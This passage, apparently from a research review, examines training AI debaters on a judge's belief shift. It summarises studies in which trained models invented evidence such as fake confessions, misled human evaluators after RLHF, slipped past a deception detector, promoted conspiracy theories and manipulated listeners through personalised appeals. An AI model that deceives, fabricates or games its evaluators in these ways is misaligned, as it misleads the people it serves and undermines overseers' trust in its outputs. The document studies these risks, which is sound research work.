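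The researchers also estimated the effect of combining the most effective model, instruction, training and personalization. They fitted a statistical model to predict which combinations would persuade best, then examined the 500 conversations with the highest predictions. These moved people 15.9 points on average, and 26.1 points if they had initially disagreed. The AI made an average of 22.5 claims per conversation, of which 30.0% were inaccurate. (The figures in the earlier preprint by Hackenburg and colleagues were 22.1 claims and 29.7%.) The averages for the whole study were 5.6 claims and 16.0%. The 500 conversations therefore contained about seven inaccurate claims each, compared with about one in an average conversation.

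### Why the errors look like a byproduct

False claims may make dense conversations persuasive, since there is no limit to how striking an invented statistic can be. They may also be a side effect of making a model say more than it reliably knows. *How do AI models persuade?*, the UK AI Security Institute's summary of the study, suggests the second explanation, that models run out of reliable facts as they make more claims and turn to weaker material. This fits the table, where the added claims were less accurate than the ones the models made anyway.

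The researchers tested the first explanation by telling the larger Llama model (405 billion parameters) to use fabricated information. Compared with the ordinary instruction to use facts, this raised the share of inaccurate claims by 2.5 percentage points. It didn't make the model more persuasive; the estimated change in persuasion was −0.7 points, with a plausible range of −1.7 to +0.3.

This was a weak test because the model barely followed the instruction. About 73% of its claims were still accurate, compared with about 75% under the ordinary instruction. A model that fabricated freely and skillfully might have persuaded more people.

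A second analysis, using every condition in the study, tested whether false claims were especially persuasive. Among conditions with the same total number of claims, those with more false claims did not reliably change attitudes more in any of the experiments. In the third experiment they changed attitudes less. Each additional accurate claim was associated with 0.31 points of attitude change, and each additional inaccurate claim with about 0.01.

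### AI against champion debaters

If AI persuades by volume, people who can't write as fast should lose to it even if they argue well. Hackenburg and colleagues tested this in experiments that began in late 2025. They recruited 56 debaters who had all reached at least the semifinals of a leading international tournament, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues and did about eight hours of paid research on them. They moved listeners 8.3 points relative to a control group, and AI models instructed to use facts moved listeners 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

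Forty-three of the debaters returned for eight hours of coaching. They could practice against the AI, read its instructions and see how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the listener. They could also see what the AI would have written at any point in those conversations. Afterward they made 1.6 more claims per conversation, a 54% increase, which implies a rise from about 3 claims to between 4 and 5. Their persuasiveness rose by 1.0 point, which could have been chance. When the researchers analyzed both rounds together, the AI led the debaters before coaching by 6.0 points and the coached debaters by 4.1 points.

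The AI's lead over the coached debaters disappeared only when the researchers held it to roughly the debaters' length and speed. Normally it wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. Under these limits, the AI made 12 claims per conversation instead of 37, and its advantage was 0.0 points, with a plausible range from −1.7 to 1.6. Listeners' ratings of its arguments and of how much they had learned each fell by about 12 points, and their ratings of how well it understood them fell by about half as much.

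Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims (on a logarithmic scale) accounted for 89% of the differences in persuasiveness. On such a scale, each extra claim adds less than the one before. The AI gained 4.2 points when it went from 12 claims to 37, or about 0.17 per extra claim. The slowed-down AI made more than twice as many claims as the coached debaters but was only as persuasive as they were, so the debaters seem to have persuaded more per claim.

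Listeners responded to the volume of claims but mostly failed to notice the errors. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with the listener's sense that the persuader had "lied or made things up." Accurate and inaccurate claims were equally associated with listeners feeling that they had learned a lot, and about equally associated with attitude change. The 2025 data had suggested that false claims persuade less than true ones, and neither study found that they persuade more.

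Even if false claims were only as persuasive as true ones, a belief-shift reward would give a debater that had run out of reliable facts no reason to stop making claims. The errors might begin as a byproduct of making many claims, but the reward would do nothing to remove them. Training might also produce particularly persuasive falsehoods, which these experiments didn't look for.

Hackenburg and colleagues offer three possible reasons why the number of claims matters. Each claim may add a little to the case. A longer list may be more likely to include the one argument that a particular listener finds convincing. Or listeners may treat the number of arguments as a sign that the case is strong, without weighing each one. The data can't distinguish between these explanations. The third can be a sensible way to judge a debate, though it sounds the most like a weakness in the judge.

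### When the side with more arguments should win

If the correct side of a question usually has more evidence behind it, the numbers of arguments available to the two sides are evidence of which side is correct. *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate* (Heckett and Conitzer, 2025) describes how a judge could use these numbers.

In one example, a politician wants to know whether past minimum-wage increases were mostly followed by higher or lower productivity. Of 40 increases, one economist can truthfully cite 32 as support and an opposing economist can cite the other 8, but the politician doesn't know which economist has the 32. The politician has time to check only four examples from each. Both economists can supply four, so the politician learns nothing from the eight examples.

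The solution is to make some examples count for more than others, for reasons unrelated to the question. For example, the politician could announce a preference for countries with seven-letter names. The economist with 32 examples is more likely to have some that qualify.

A more systematic rule uses a random ranking. Before the debate, the politician ranks every possible set of four examples for each economist in one random order and announces that the higher-ranked set will win. Each economist then submits the highest-ranked set they can truthfully offer. The economist with 32 examples can choose four in 35,960 ways, while the economist with 8 can choose four in only 70. Each of these 36,030 sets is equally likely to rank highest, so the economist with 8 examples wins with probability 70/36,030, or about 0.2%.

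In general, if the side that should win has m possible submissions and the other side has n, this rule picks the wrong side with probability n/(m + n). Heckett and Conitzer show that no rule can do much better in every case if neither debater knows what the other could say. They construct debates in which any rule errs with probability at least n/(2m).

If the debaters do know each other's options, the judge can do better still. The politician "highlights" a small random fraction of the possible submissions and lets a highlighted submission beat any that isn't highlighted. For each pair of highlighted submissions, the politician flips a coin in advance to decide which side would win. In the example, the stronger economist would have about 162 highlighted submissions to choose from, and the weaker economist would usually have none. If the weaker one does have a few, the stronger one can almost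 always find a submission that beats them all. This rule picks the right economist at least 99.99% of the time.

These results depend on several conditions:

- The judge can verify every argument submitted, and a debater who submits a false one loses immediately.
- The side that should win has more true arguments available.
- The judge knows what arguments might exist and how likely each possible situation is.
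- The judge announces a rule in advance and follows it.
- The debaters understand the rule and choose their best submission under it.

Without verification, the method does no better than chance. Heckett and Conitzer suppose that the politician recognizes 200 historical periods in which a wage increase might have occurred. If nobody can check, either economist can cite any of the 200 as support. Both then have the same number of possible submissions, so the ranking rule picks the wrong side half the time.

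Whether the right side has more arguments depends on the proposition. It probably has more for the mask claim, where most of the good measurements should support the same side. For the minimum-wage claim, counting historical examples might answer the question about productivity, but it wouldn't show how much weight to give the people who lose their jobs. For the promise claim, a debater can split one consideration into five or combine five into one, so the number of arguments is very weak evidence of which side is right.

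A belief-shift reward also has no announced rule. It depends on the judge's reaction, which the judge may not be able to explain. Even a judge who wanted to follow one of these rules would struggle because the full table of outcomes for the politician's debate has about 65 million rows and as many columns. Heckett and Conitzer prove that deciding whether an error-free rule exists is NP-complete, which means no known method solves every large case efficiently.

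Heckett and Conitzer's rules don't reward volume either. Each economist submits exactly four examples, and the rule reveals how many each had to choose from. The number of claims a language model makes is much weaker evidence. In the 2025 experiments, the models argued for whatever position the researchers assigned, and the instruction to use facts tripled or quadrupled their claims even though the underlying evidence hadn't changed. A judge who knows this should learn almost nothing from a debater making 25 claims rather than fewer, though the claims themselves may still be informative.

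### Twenty-five claims and time to check three

Suppose a debater arguing for a higher minimum wage makes 25 factual claims, of which 18 are true and 7 are false. That is close to the error rate in the most persuasive conversations. The judge has time to check three, chosen at random. The probability that all three are true is

18/25 × 17/24 × 16/23 ≈ 0.35

so the judge misses every false claim about a third of the time. On average, the judge finds 0.84 false claims and leaves about six in place.

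The debater's incentive to include false claims depends on what the judge does after finding one. Suppose each claim the judge accepts, true or false, moves the judge 0.3 points. The 18 true claims alone would earn the debater 5.4 points. If the judge simply ignores any claim that fails a check, adding the 7 false ones raises the expected reward to about 7.2, so the debater benefits from including them.

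If the judge instead dismisses the whole case after finding one false claim, as the politician would, the debater earns 7.5 points 35% of the time and nothing otherwise, for an average of about 2.7. Under this rule, even one false claim lowers the expected reward. Adding it to n true claims gives a total of n + 1, and all three checks miss it with probability (n − 2)/(n + 1). The expected reward is therefore 0.3 × (n − 2), compared with 0.3 × n without the false claim, so the debater loses the value of two claims however long the list is.

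The listeners in the 2026 experiments were much closer to the lenient judge, or to one who checks nothing. The strict rule also needs reliable checks, because a single mistaken check would lead the judge to reject an honest case.

The judge could also hear fewer claims. If each debater may make only three, the judge can check them all, but hears only 3 true claims when there might have been 18. For a question like the politician's, the ranking rule makes up for most of this loss. Three examples can be chosen from 32 in 4,960 ways and from 8 in 56 ways, so a judge who checked three examples from each economist would pick the wrong side about 1% of the time.

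## Deception: false claims, misleading claims and claims the model itself accepts

A judge who has time to check three claims looks for false ones. But a debater can also mislead the judge with true statements or by leaving something out, and a model may make a false claim without recognizing that it is false. A belief-shift reward gives a debater no reason to avoid any of these. When researchers trained models on such a reward in a simulated courtroom, the amount of evidence the models invented rose from about one piece per trial to more than six.

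### Five tactics that earn the same reward

Suppose a debater is arguing for the minimum-wage claim, and its notes describe two studies of past increases. In town A, the increase had no effect on employment. In town B, employment grew by 1% after the increase but by 3% in similar towns nearby, and the researchers concluded that the increase had slowed job growth.

| Tactic | What the debater does |
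|---|---|
| Lying | Tells the judge that the town B study found no lost jobs |
| Misleading with a true statement | Tells the judge that employment in town B grew after the increase |
| Selective omission | Describes the town A study and never mentions town B |
| Fabrication from error | Cites a study of town C that doesn't exist, and would call it real if asked |
| Coercive pressure | Tells the judge, "You must now be at least 90% sure" |

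A debater deceives a judge when it uses a statement or omission to lead the judge to a false belief that the debater's own information contradicts. The lie about town B and the misleading statement about its growth are both deceptive. Omissions are harder to classify because they depend on what the judge expects. A judge who knows that the debater must argue for the claim will expect one-sided evidence, but a judge who takes the debater for a neutral advisor won't. The invented study of town C also misleads the judge, but the debater isn't concealing anything it knows. If it knew that the study didn't exist, citing it would be a lie. Coercive pressure doesn't have to involve a false statement.

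Philosophers disagree about what counts as deception. Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025) review the dispute in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue from Language Models with Multi-Turn RL*. The traditional definition of deceiving is causing someone to believe something false. Critics consider this too broad because it includes honest mistakes, so some philosophers also require intent. Others would count letting a person keep a false belief.

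Suppose that each of the five tactics moves the judge's agreement from 40 to 55. The debater's reward is 0.15 each time, and it would also be 0.15 for an equally persuasive honest account of both studies. The formula b₁ − b₀ contains only the judge's two ratings, so a developer who sees only the reward can't tell these cases apart.

Abdulhai and colleagues met the same problem when measuring deception. One earlier measure added up the changes in a listener's beliefs over a conversation, so it gave the same score to a listener who had learned something and one who had been misled. They replaced it with "belief misalignment," the distance between the listener's beliefs and the facts. In one of their settings, a seller describes a house to a buyer. If the buyer ends up sure that the house has a garage when it doesn't, misalignment is high whichever tactic the seller used. This measure matched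 people's judgments of deception better than the alternatives did.

Developers can measure belief misalignment only if they can list the facts. They could do this for the mask claim or for what the study of town B reported, but not for the minimum-wage and promise claims themselves. A debater arguing about the promise claim can still lie about what the law requires or what would happen to the people involved. As Carro and colleagues use the term, a debater assigned to a side it rejects is also lying about its conclusion, but a judge who knows that the sides were assigned is not deceived by that lie.

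### Training a prosecutor on a juror's belief

Wei and colleagues based their courtroom experiment, published in October 2026, on records of criminal trials at London's Old Bailey between 1674 and 1913. They used an existing dataset that presents each trial as a game with a charge and a numbered list of evidence. The list makes fabrications countable, because any specific fact the prosecutor presents as evidence is invented if it isn't on the list. They trained on 1,121 trials and kept 100 for testing.

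Each game went as follows:

1. The prosecutor, a small open model (Qwen3-4B or Qwen3-8B), read the charge and the evidence. Its instructions were to maximize the chance of conviction and to be honest about what it presented.
2. It made its case to a simulated juror, a larger Qwen model that couldn't see the evidence list.
3. The juror replied and gave a probability that the defendant was guilty. The prosecutor then argued again, for three rounds in all.
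4. The prosecutor's reward was the juror's final probability minus the starting one, plus a small bonus for correct formatting.

After 100 training steps, the prosecutors were far more persuasive. With a stubborn juror, whose belief began at 0.1, the average belief shift rose from 0.49 to 0.86 for the smaller model and from 0.37 to 0.86 for the larger one. Fabrications rose from about one per game to more than six.

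The researchers also had a language model check each transcript for 42 persuasion strategies, 11 of which they classed as misaligned. These included false information (inventing evidence), misrepresentation (distorting a real item on the list) and belief coercion (dictating what the juror should conclude). The number of different misaligned strategies per game rose by more than 25%. Doctoral students reviewed the language model's verdicts on 30 transcripts and agreed with 95% of those verdicts.

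In one trial, two men were accused of stealing a sailor's bag of clothes. After the first round, the juror put the probability of guilt at 0.45 and remarked that nobody had seen the theft or confessed to it. The trained prosecutor wrote in its reasoning that it had to close this gap. In the second round, it cited a handwritten confession by one of the defendants and surveillance video from the pub where the men had met the sailor. Neither was on the evidence list, and surveillance video did not exist at the time of the trial, which took place before 1914.

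The juror's explanation had shown what kind of evidence would be worth inventing. A judge who explains their doubts between rounds helps an honest debater address them, but helps a dishonest debater just as much.

### Why the stubborn juror made fabrication worse

The researchers also trained prosecutors with a neutral juror, who began at 0.5. After training, the smaller model used false information in 73% of these games, compared with nearly all of the games with the stubborn juror.

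A prosecutor could gain more by persuading the stubborn juror, whose belief could rise by 0.9, than the neutral juror, whose belief could rise by only 0.5. But the stubborn juror was harder to persuade because its instructions were to require overwhelming, corroborated proof and give little weight to circumstantial points. Few trial records contain such proof, so a prosecutor would often fail by keeping to the record but could succeed by inventing a confession.

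Both jurors were also told that the prosecutor might reveal only part of the evidence, but that "the evidence they do reveal is always true." The stubborn juror therefore fully trusted that the evidence was real, while doubting what it proved. A developer trying to make judges harder to fool could easily create the same combination in people by choosing judges who demand strong evidence but can't check it, and who would therefore reward a strong invented case after rejecting a weak honest one.

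Wei and colleagues also tested the two trained models outside the courtroom. They used the house sale and a conversation in which a nutritionist advises a patient on how to have more energy, both settings from Abdulhai and colleagues that the models had not trained on. Both models fabricated substantially more than before training, and the larger model's fabrications more than doubled. A follow-up found the same general pattern in a 14-billion-parameter model whose prompt also listed permitted and forbidden strategies.

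### Which strategies went with larger shifts

Training might have produced fabrication because fabrication persuaded the juror better than anything else did. To test this, Wei and colleagues collected 8,800 transcripts from the 100 test trials, using several prompts, including some that told the prosecutor to use only one named strategy. Because some trials have stronger evidence and some prompts produce better arguments, they subtracted the average effect of each trial and of each combination of model and prompt. They then calculated how strongly each of the 42 strategies was associated with the juror's final belief.

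Misrepresentation, belief coercion and false information were among the strategies most strongly associated with a high final belief, but so were some honest strategies, including appeals to logic. A prosecutor could therefore have earned high rewards legitimately. Because the reward did not distinguish honest strategies from deceptive ones, training could settle on whichever effective strategies were easiest to find. For a small model, inventing a confession may be easier than building a better argument from the real evidence.

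These are correlations, and for belief coercion the direction of causation is doubtful. The check covered the whole transcript, so a prosecutor who announced in the third round that guilt was now 98% certain may have done so because the juror was already close to convinced. The association is easier to interpret for an invented confession, because the confession gives the juror a reason to change its mind.

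### Do the models know that they are inventing?

Wei and colleagues tested this by asking the models about their own fabrications. For each model, they took 100 invented claims from before training, 100 from halfway through and 100 from the end. They then asked the model at each of those stages whether the claims were true.

The researchers asked about the claim in two ways. In the direct version, the model saw the case and the evidence list, followed by the claim. In the other version, they replayed the conversation until just before the fabrication. The judge then interrupted to ask about the claim, and the prosecutor had to answer truthfully.

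Three results stand out:

- Claims invented later in training were easier to recognize as false. The fabrications had become more blatant.
- Models from later in training were worse at recognizing the same claims.
- Models accepted more of the false claims when asked in the role of prosecutor than when asked directly.

Wei and colleagues conclude that some of the fabrication is deception and some is hallucination, in which the model fails to notice that the evidence doesn't support its claim. The second result suggests that training on belief shift can turn deception into hallucination, with the model gradually losing the ability to tell that its evidence is invented.

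Other explanations are possible. All the claims in this test were false, so a model that had become more inclined to answer "true" to everything would have produced the same result. A model that answers "true" in the middle of a trial may also do so to support its case. The rise in errors under direct questioning is harder to explain this way, but a model's answers are still only indirect evidence of what it believes.

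One way to try to catch deceptive debaters is to look for signs that they know their claims are false. This could work on a debater that lies about town B, but it would probably miss one that accepts its own invented study of town C, although the judge would be equally misled.

### Earlier evidence from human evaluators

The juror in the courtroom was a language model. Two years earlier, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) provided evidence that ordinary training on human feedback can teach models to mislead people. The researchers trained two models of about 7 billion parameters each, one to answer questions about long passages and the other to write short programs. They then hired people to check the outputs, allowing three minutes for an answer and ten for a program.

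Training raised people's approval rate for the models' work by 6.0 to 14.3 percentage points, depending on the setup, but barely improved the work. The table shows how often people approved wrong outputs.

| Task | Source of the training reward | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading questions | Human ratings of arguments about the passages | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading questions | General preferences of chatbot users | 46.7% | 70.2% |
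| Programming | Two simple tests, like those people tend to write | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The reading model invented evidence both before and after training. Before training, the inventions were sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant to the answer. Afterward, they were more convincing. In one case, the trained model made up economic statistics to support a wrong answer, and an evaluator agreed because of them. The trained model also argued more consistently, whereas the untrained one sometimes switched to defending the other answer partway through.

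This is almost the reverse of what happened in the courtroom, where training made fabrications more numerous and cruder. The difference is probably due to the judges. The simulated juror accepted whatever the prosecutor presented as evidence, so crude fabrications worked. The people who rated arguments for the first reward in the table could sometimes recognize a bad one, so training favored better ones. If so, training debaters on the beliefs of human judges might produce fewer but better disguised fabrications than the courtroom did.

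Wen and colleagues also trained models on whether their outputs were correct. Those models improved at the task and, when they were wrong, misled people far less often. This result is reassuring about reinforcement learning in general, but the training requires known correct answers, which contested propositions don't have.

They then tried a detector that looks for signs of deception in a model's internal activity. It had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did little better than chance on the model trained with human feedback, possibly because this model did not represent its errors as errors. That would fit the later finding that models accept some of their own fabrications.

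Wei and colleagues report in their review that other researchers have since found that training on feedback can lead to manipulation or more general dishonesty. Their own experiment went further by making the change in the listener's belief the whole objective.

### Arguing for and against conspiracy theories

Truth might still have an advantage with human judges if true claims are easier to argue for. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues tested this in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (2026) with 3,996 Americans in four studies. The studies included only people who named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it between 25 and 75. An AI model then argued for or against the theory. A fact-checking system rated 91% of the theories as false and 2% as true.

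The table shows the change in belief, in points out of 100, for models that were allowed to invent evidence. The last column shows the share of supporting claims that the fact-checking system rated false when the models argued for the theory.

| Model | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it | False claims when arguing for |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
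| GPT-4o, standard | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 88.6% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82.1% |

Refuting false theories did not consistently shift beliefs more than promoting them. With both versions of GPT-4o, the difference was small enough to be chance. Some newer models shifted beliefs more when refuting the theories, and others when promoting them. One participant in the second study went from 49% to 99% confident that the government controls people's behavior with chemicals sprayed from aircraft, after GPT-4o supplied fabricated evidence for it. On average, a debater rewarded for belief shift would have received about as much reward for promoting a false theory as for refuting it.

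GPT-5.2 was an exception. When asked to promote a conspiracy theory, it usually argued against the theory, and belief fell by 14.0 points. This shows that a developer can produce a model that won't readily mislead people on request. The study didn't address whether this tendency would survive training that rewards every successful attempt.

People did not reliably think better of the AI when it argued for the truth, either. In the first study, participants rated the AI's arguments higher when it promoted the theory, and felt that it had given them more new information. But across all four studies, ratings were somewhat higher when the AI argued against the theory, counting only conversations in which it argued as instructed.

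Lies weren't essential to the effect. Costello and colleagues found that in the quarter of conversations where GPT-4o's claims were most accurate, it still raised belief in the theory by 10.7 points in the first study and 11.5 in the second, nearly as much as in the average conversation. The AI could mention a suspicious but true fact without its innocent explanation, or put two true facts side by side so that they suggested a false conclusion. Researchers call this paltering, and reporting that employment grew in town B is another example. A fact-checker who examined each statement would have found few errors.

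### Where truth did have an advantage

Two asymmetries favored truth, the first of which was in the size of individual changes. In the first study, arguing against a theory moved 16% of people by at least 40 points, while arguing for it moved only 7% that far. The average changes were similar because arguing for the theory produced more small shifts. A reward that counted only shifts of at least 40 points would have favored the accurate side by more than two to one, though a model trained on it might also learn to produce large shifts toward falsehoods.

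The second asymmetry was in what people would say in public. In the fourth study, participants wrote a mock social media post about the theory before and after the conversation, and said how likely they would be to share it. After the AI argued against the theory, the share of people who would post in favor of it fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the share who would post against it rose by 22.2. When Claude or Grok argued for the theory, the share who would post in favor of it rose by less than 9 points, which could have been due to chance. Gemini produced no clear change.

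The gap remained even among people whose private belief hadn't moved toward the AI's position. Costello and colleagues suggest that people are more careful when they might spread something false, partly because their reputation is at stake. If so, asking judges what they would defend in public might track the truth better than asking what they believe. Nobody has tested that as a training reward. On moral or political questions, people may also keep quiet about a view because it is unpopular.

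*Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (Schoenegger, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which people took a ten-question quiz, with bonuses for the most accurate, while a persuader tried to steer them toward the correct answer on some questions and the wrong one on others. The participants knew that their partner's input might not be helpful. The AI persuader, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, raised their accuracy when it argued for correct answers and lowered it when it argued for wrong ones. In both cases it was more persuasive than human persuaders, who could also earn bonuses. Some of the wrong answers were made up. For example, one question asked whether the Incan or the "Shiamesh" civilization lacked a written language, but the researchers had invented the Shiamesh.

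### When inventing evidence pays

These results seem to conflict with an experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, in which telling a model to use fabricated information did not make it more persuasive. In the courtroom, fabrication was associated with larger belief shifts.

The difference in how much the models invented explains some of this. The model in that experiment barely followed the instruction, whereas training increased the prosecutors' inventions several-fold. Training also reinforces the inventions that work, while a model given only an instruction has to guess which ones will.

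The supply of true evidence probably matters as well. On this account, a false claim is no more persuasive than a true one, but it lets a debater continue when the true ones have run out. A model arguing about British politics can find many true facts for either side, so replacing some of them with false ones gains it little. A prosecutor has limited evidence, and once the juror has heard it all, the prosecutor can add something new only by inventing it. Conspiracy theories also have little true evidence to support them. The standard version of GPT-4o made false claims about five times as often when arguing for them as when arguing against them (22.8% compared with 4.5%), and was about equally persuasive in both directions.

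The results for the newer models in the conspiracy study fit the first part of this account. Claude made far fewer false claims than Gemini or Grok but raised belief in the theories the most. These models differ in many other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

One of the courtroom transcripts fits less well. In a forgery trial, the evidence included a letter in which the defendant acknowledged that the documents weren't genuine. By the final round the juror's rating was already 0.92, so the prosecutor could gain at most another 0.08. The prosecutor still invented a forensic examiner, bank records and a recorded confession. A model that has learned to fabricate may keep doing so if nothing discourages it, even when the real evidence would have been enough.

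### From simulated jurors to human judges

The courtroom result depends on a simulated juror that accepted claims of surveillance video from before 1914, partly because of its instructions. But simulated judges differ from people in other ways too. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) compared language models' judgments of whether an argument would change someone's mind with what had actually persuaded people, and found only slight agreement. The models gave more weight than people did to signs of credibility, and less to novelty and emotional engagement. Forensic experts and official documents are signs of credibility, so the prosecutors may have learned to invent the kind of evidence that language models find convincing. Wei and colleagues also cite *Learning to Persuade Exposes How Easily LLMs Abandon Correct Beliefs* (Bozdag and colleagues, 2026), whose title describes a related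 weakness.

With human judges, training might therefore favor other kinds of deception, such as those that rely on surprising facts or moving stories. The conspiracy and quiz experiments show that people can be misled in large numbers, so replacing the juror with a person would change which falsehoods succeed but wouldn't remove the incentive to deceive.

Another limit is that the prosecutors were models with only 4 or 8 billion parameters, much weaker than the leading models of 2026. A stronger model recalls more facts correctly and should be better at detecting its own mistakes, but it could also fabricate more plausible evidence. The false claims by Claude, Gemini and Grok show that capable models will fabricate when permitted to, but not how much they would fabricate after training on belief shift with instructions to be honest.

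The prosecutor may have fabricated more evidence because the fixed list gave it so little to work with. The list also made fabrication easy to count. A debater arguing about the minimum wage can draw on decades of research, so it would have less need to invent a study, and an auditor would find it much harder to prove that a study didn't exist. Training is more likely to teach the debater to select true findings that leave the judge with a false impression, like the growth in town B. To detect that, an auditor would have to know what the judge would have concluded from a fair selection.

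The promise claim leaves less room for invented evidence, because people rarely use statistics to decide what they owe a friend. A debater could still misstate the law or invent a consensus among philosophers. It could also tell the judge that only a disloyal person would break the promise. That remark pressures the judge without making a claim that a fact-checker could verify, and the debater is rewarded if the judge's agreement rises.

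## Personalization to the judge

Personalization means adapting arguments to what a debater knows or infers about a particular judge. For example, a remark that only a disloyal person would break a promise puts more pressure on a judge who values loyalty than on one who doesn't. A belief-shift reward gives the debater an incentive to choose the remarks most likely to work on its judge. In the largest experiments, giving AI models a profile of the listener made them only slightly more persuasive. But in simulations, models trained on users' approval learned to manipulate the few users who responded to manipulation, while behaving normally with everyone else.

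### Three ways to adapt an argument

Suppose a debater is arguing for the minimum-wage claim before a judge called Ruth, who owns a café with six employees. She says a higher wage would force her to lay someone off. She also says nobody who works full time should need public benefits, and her messages suggest she worries about what her staff think of her.

The debater could answer the judge's objection by describing what happened to jobs in small restaurants after earlier minimum wage increases, as a good teacher would. This becomes manipulation if the debater describes only the studies that found no job losses and lets her think there are no others.

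A debater could also start from a premise Ruth already accepts. If she believes full-time workers shouldn't need benefits, the fact that some do at current wages gives her a reason to support an increase. She can examine each step and reject the conclusion if it doesn't follow. On a contested proposition, the debater may have to start from the judge's own premises, because no premise is acceptable to everyone. But if Ruth wrongly believed that most of her customers earned the minimum wage, a debater that knew otherwise could exploit her mistake by telling her that the increase would pay for itself in extra sales.

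Finally, the debater could tell her that owners who really care about their staff support the increase. This gives her no information about wages and can persuade her only by playing on her worry, so it is manipulation. But using what the debater knows about her identity or weaknesses isn't always wrong. A café owner with six employees would want to know how much the increase would add to her payroll. A judge who finds percentages confusing will follow the evidence better if the debater says "three workers in a hundred."

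*The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem et al., 2026) identifies manipulation by three features, not all of which have to be present: hidden influence, exploitation of vulnerabilities, and targeting of the individual. It contrasts manipulation with openly advocating a position that the listener can evaluate on its merits. Ruth knows which side the debater is on, but she may not know why it chose a particular remark. One practical test is whether the remark would still work if the debater explained the choice. Saying "I brought up small restaurants because you mentioned layoffs" would not weaken the argument, but saying "I brought up caring owners because you seem anxious about your staff" would ruin it.

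As with deception, the reward is the same whichever approach moves Ruth.

### What a supplied profile adds

Hackenburg and colleagues tested three ways of giving a model information about the listener. In the first experiment, they added the listener's initial attitude score and their written explanation of it to the model's instructions. In the second, they fine-tuned models on conversations, about half of which came with this information and nine other facts, such as the listener's age, party, political knowledge and trust in AI. In the second and third experiments, they also gave all of this information to a reward model that chose among candidate replies.

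On average, personalization added 0.43 percentage points of attitude change, with a plausible range of 0.22 to 0.64. No personalization method added more than 1 point in any experiment, and the instruction to use facts and evidence added much more.

The 0.43 points measure only what a profile adds, because the models without one could also read the listener's objections and answer them. If Ruth had taken part, either version would have learned about the layoffs as soon as she mentioned them. The comparison therefore leaves out the effect of responding to a listener, which is much of what a good teacher does.

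### GPT-4 with and without demographic data

A smaller experiment seemed to show a much larger effect. For *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) recruited 900 Americans to debate either another person or GPT-4 on one of 30 propositions, such as whether students should have to wear uniforms. They randomly assigned each participant a side, and the opponent argued the other. In half of the conditions, the opponent could also see the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation.

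The researchers sorted the topics into three groups by how strongly people felt about them. This made 12 conditions, with 50 debates in each. Each debate had an opening, a rebuttal and a conclusion, and took about ten minutes. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

The table shows how each type of opponent changed the odds that a participant would end up agreeing more with the opponent's side, compared with a human opponent who had no profile.

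| Opponent | Change in odds | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with a profile | +81.2% | +26.0% to +160.7% |
| GPT-4 without a profile | +21.9% | −16.2% to +77.3% |
| Person with a profile | −15.7% | −42.2% to +23.0% |

The first row is also the source of the study's finding that GPT-4 with a profile was more persuasive than a person 64.4% of the time when the two weren't equally persuasive. This figure combines the effect of the profile with that of replacing a person with GPT-4.

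Comparing the first two rows isolates the effect of the profile. The original article reported that this difference was statistically significant, but *Author Correction* (2026) reports a calculation error. The profile raised the odds by 48.7%, but the plausible range runs from −2.9% to +127.6%, so the difference could be due to chance.

The two studies may therefore not conflict, since that range also includes very small effects. If the profile did help more in the debates, one likely reason is their length. Salvi and colleagues told GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences at each stage, whereas the conversations in the larger study averaged seven turns. A profile helps a model choose well when it has room for only one or two arguments, but a model that can make 25 claims can include something for every kind of listener. GPT-4's writing style hardly changed when it had a profile, and the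 researchers suspect that it raised different issues instead. If this explanation is right, limiting debaters to a few claims so that the judge can check them all would make a profile of the judge more useful.

The participants also argued for an assigned side, which a judge in debate training doesn't do. In most conditions, they tended to move further toward that side afterward. The only exception was GPT-4 with a profile. A profile may therefore have less resistance to overcome with a judge.

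### Whether the small effects set a limit

The survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) argues that researchers should ask which method of personalization works best and how much it adds, because a model with a profile can either use it or ignore it. The best personalized strategy must therefore be at least as persuasive as the best generic one, and an experiment shows only how much a particular method achieved.

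Models that haven't been trained to use a profile may use it badly. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026), a study of donation appeals, found that messages tailored to the wrong kind of person did worse than generic ones. A model that guesses Ruth's values from her age and occupation will sometimes be wrong, and those mistakes will offset some of the gains from personalization. Training on belief shift could teach the model when to guess.

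Some evidence also suggests that profiles contain little useful information. The personalized reward model added less than a point, even though it had learned from real attitude changes. Shen and colleagues had 1,035 people discuss everyday decisions with GPT-4o, then asked four language models to predict from the transcripts how each person's belief had changed. The correlation between predicted and actual changes ranged from 0.38 to 0.46. Adding the person's demographics and personality scores clearly helped only one of the four models, whose correlation rose from 0.38 to 0.42.

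A debater can also learn about a judge during the debate. *Ψ-Bench* (2026) describes a small model trained by reinforcement learning to infer a simulated client's profile from the conversation so far. Its guesses were 55% similar to the true profiles on average and made persuasion more successful.

Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensed but Not Told*, used a virtual-reality headset to give GPT-4 Turbo readings of the listener's heart rate and pupil size. Attitudes moved 0.57 points further toward the chatbot's side on a seven-point scale when the chatbot had these readings. But only 24 people took part, and the chatbot with readings also had instructions to infer the listener's state and adjust its tone. It asked fewer questions than the chatbot without readings, so the instructions may explain some of the effect.

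None of these experiments used reinforcement learning to train the persuader itself on the belief changes of people it could tell apart. The small effects are good evidence about how current models use a demographic profile, but much weaker evidence about how a trained debater would use a judge's own words.

### Models that learned whom to manipulate

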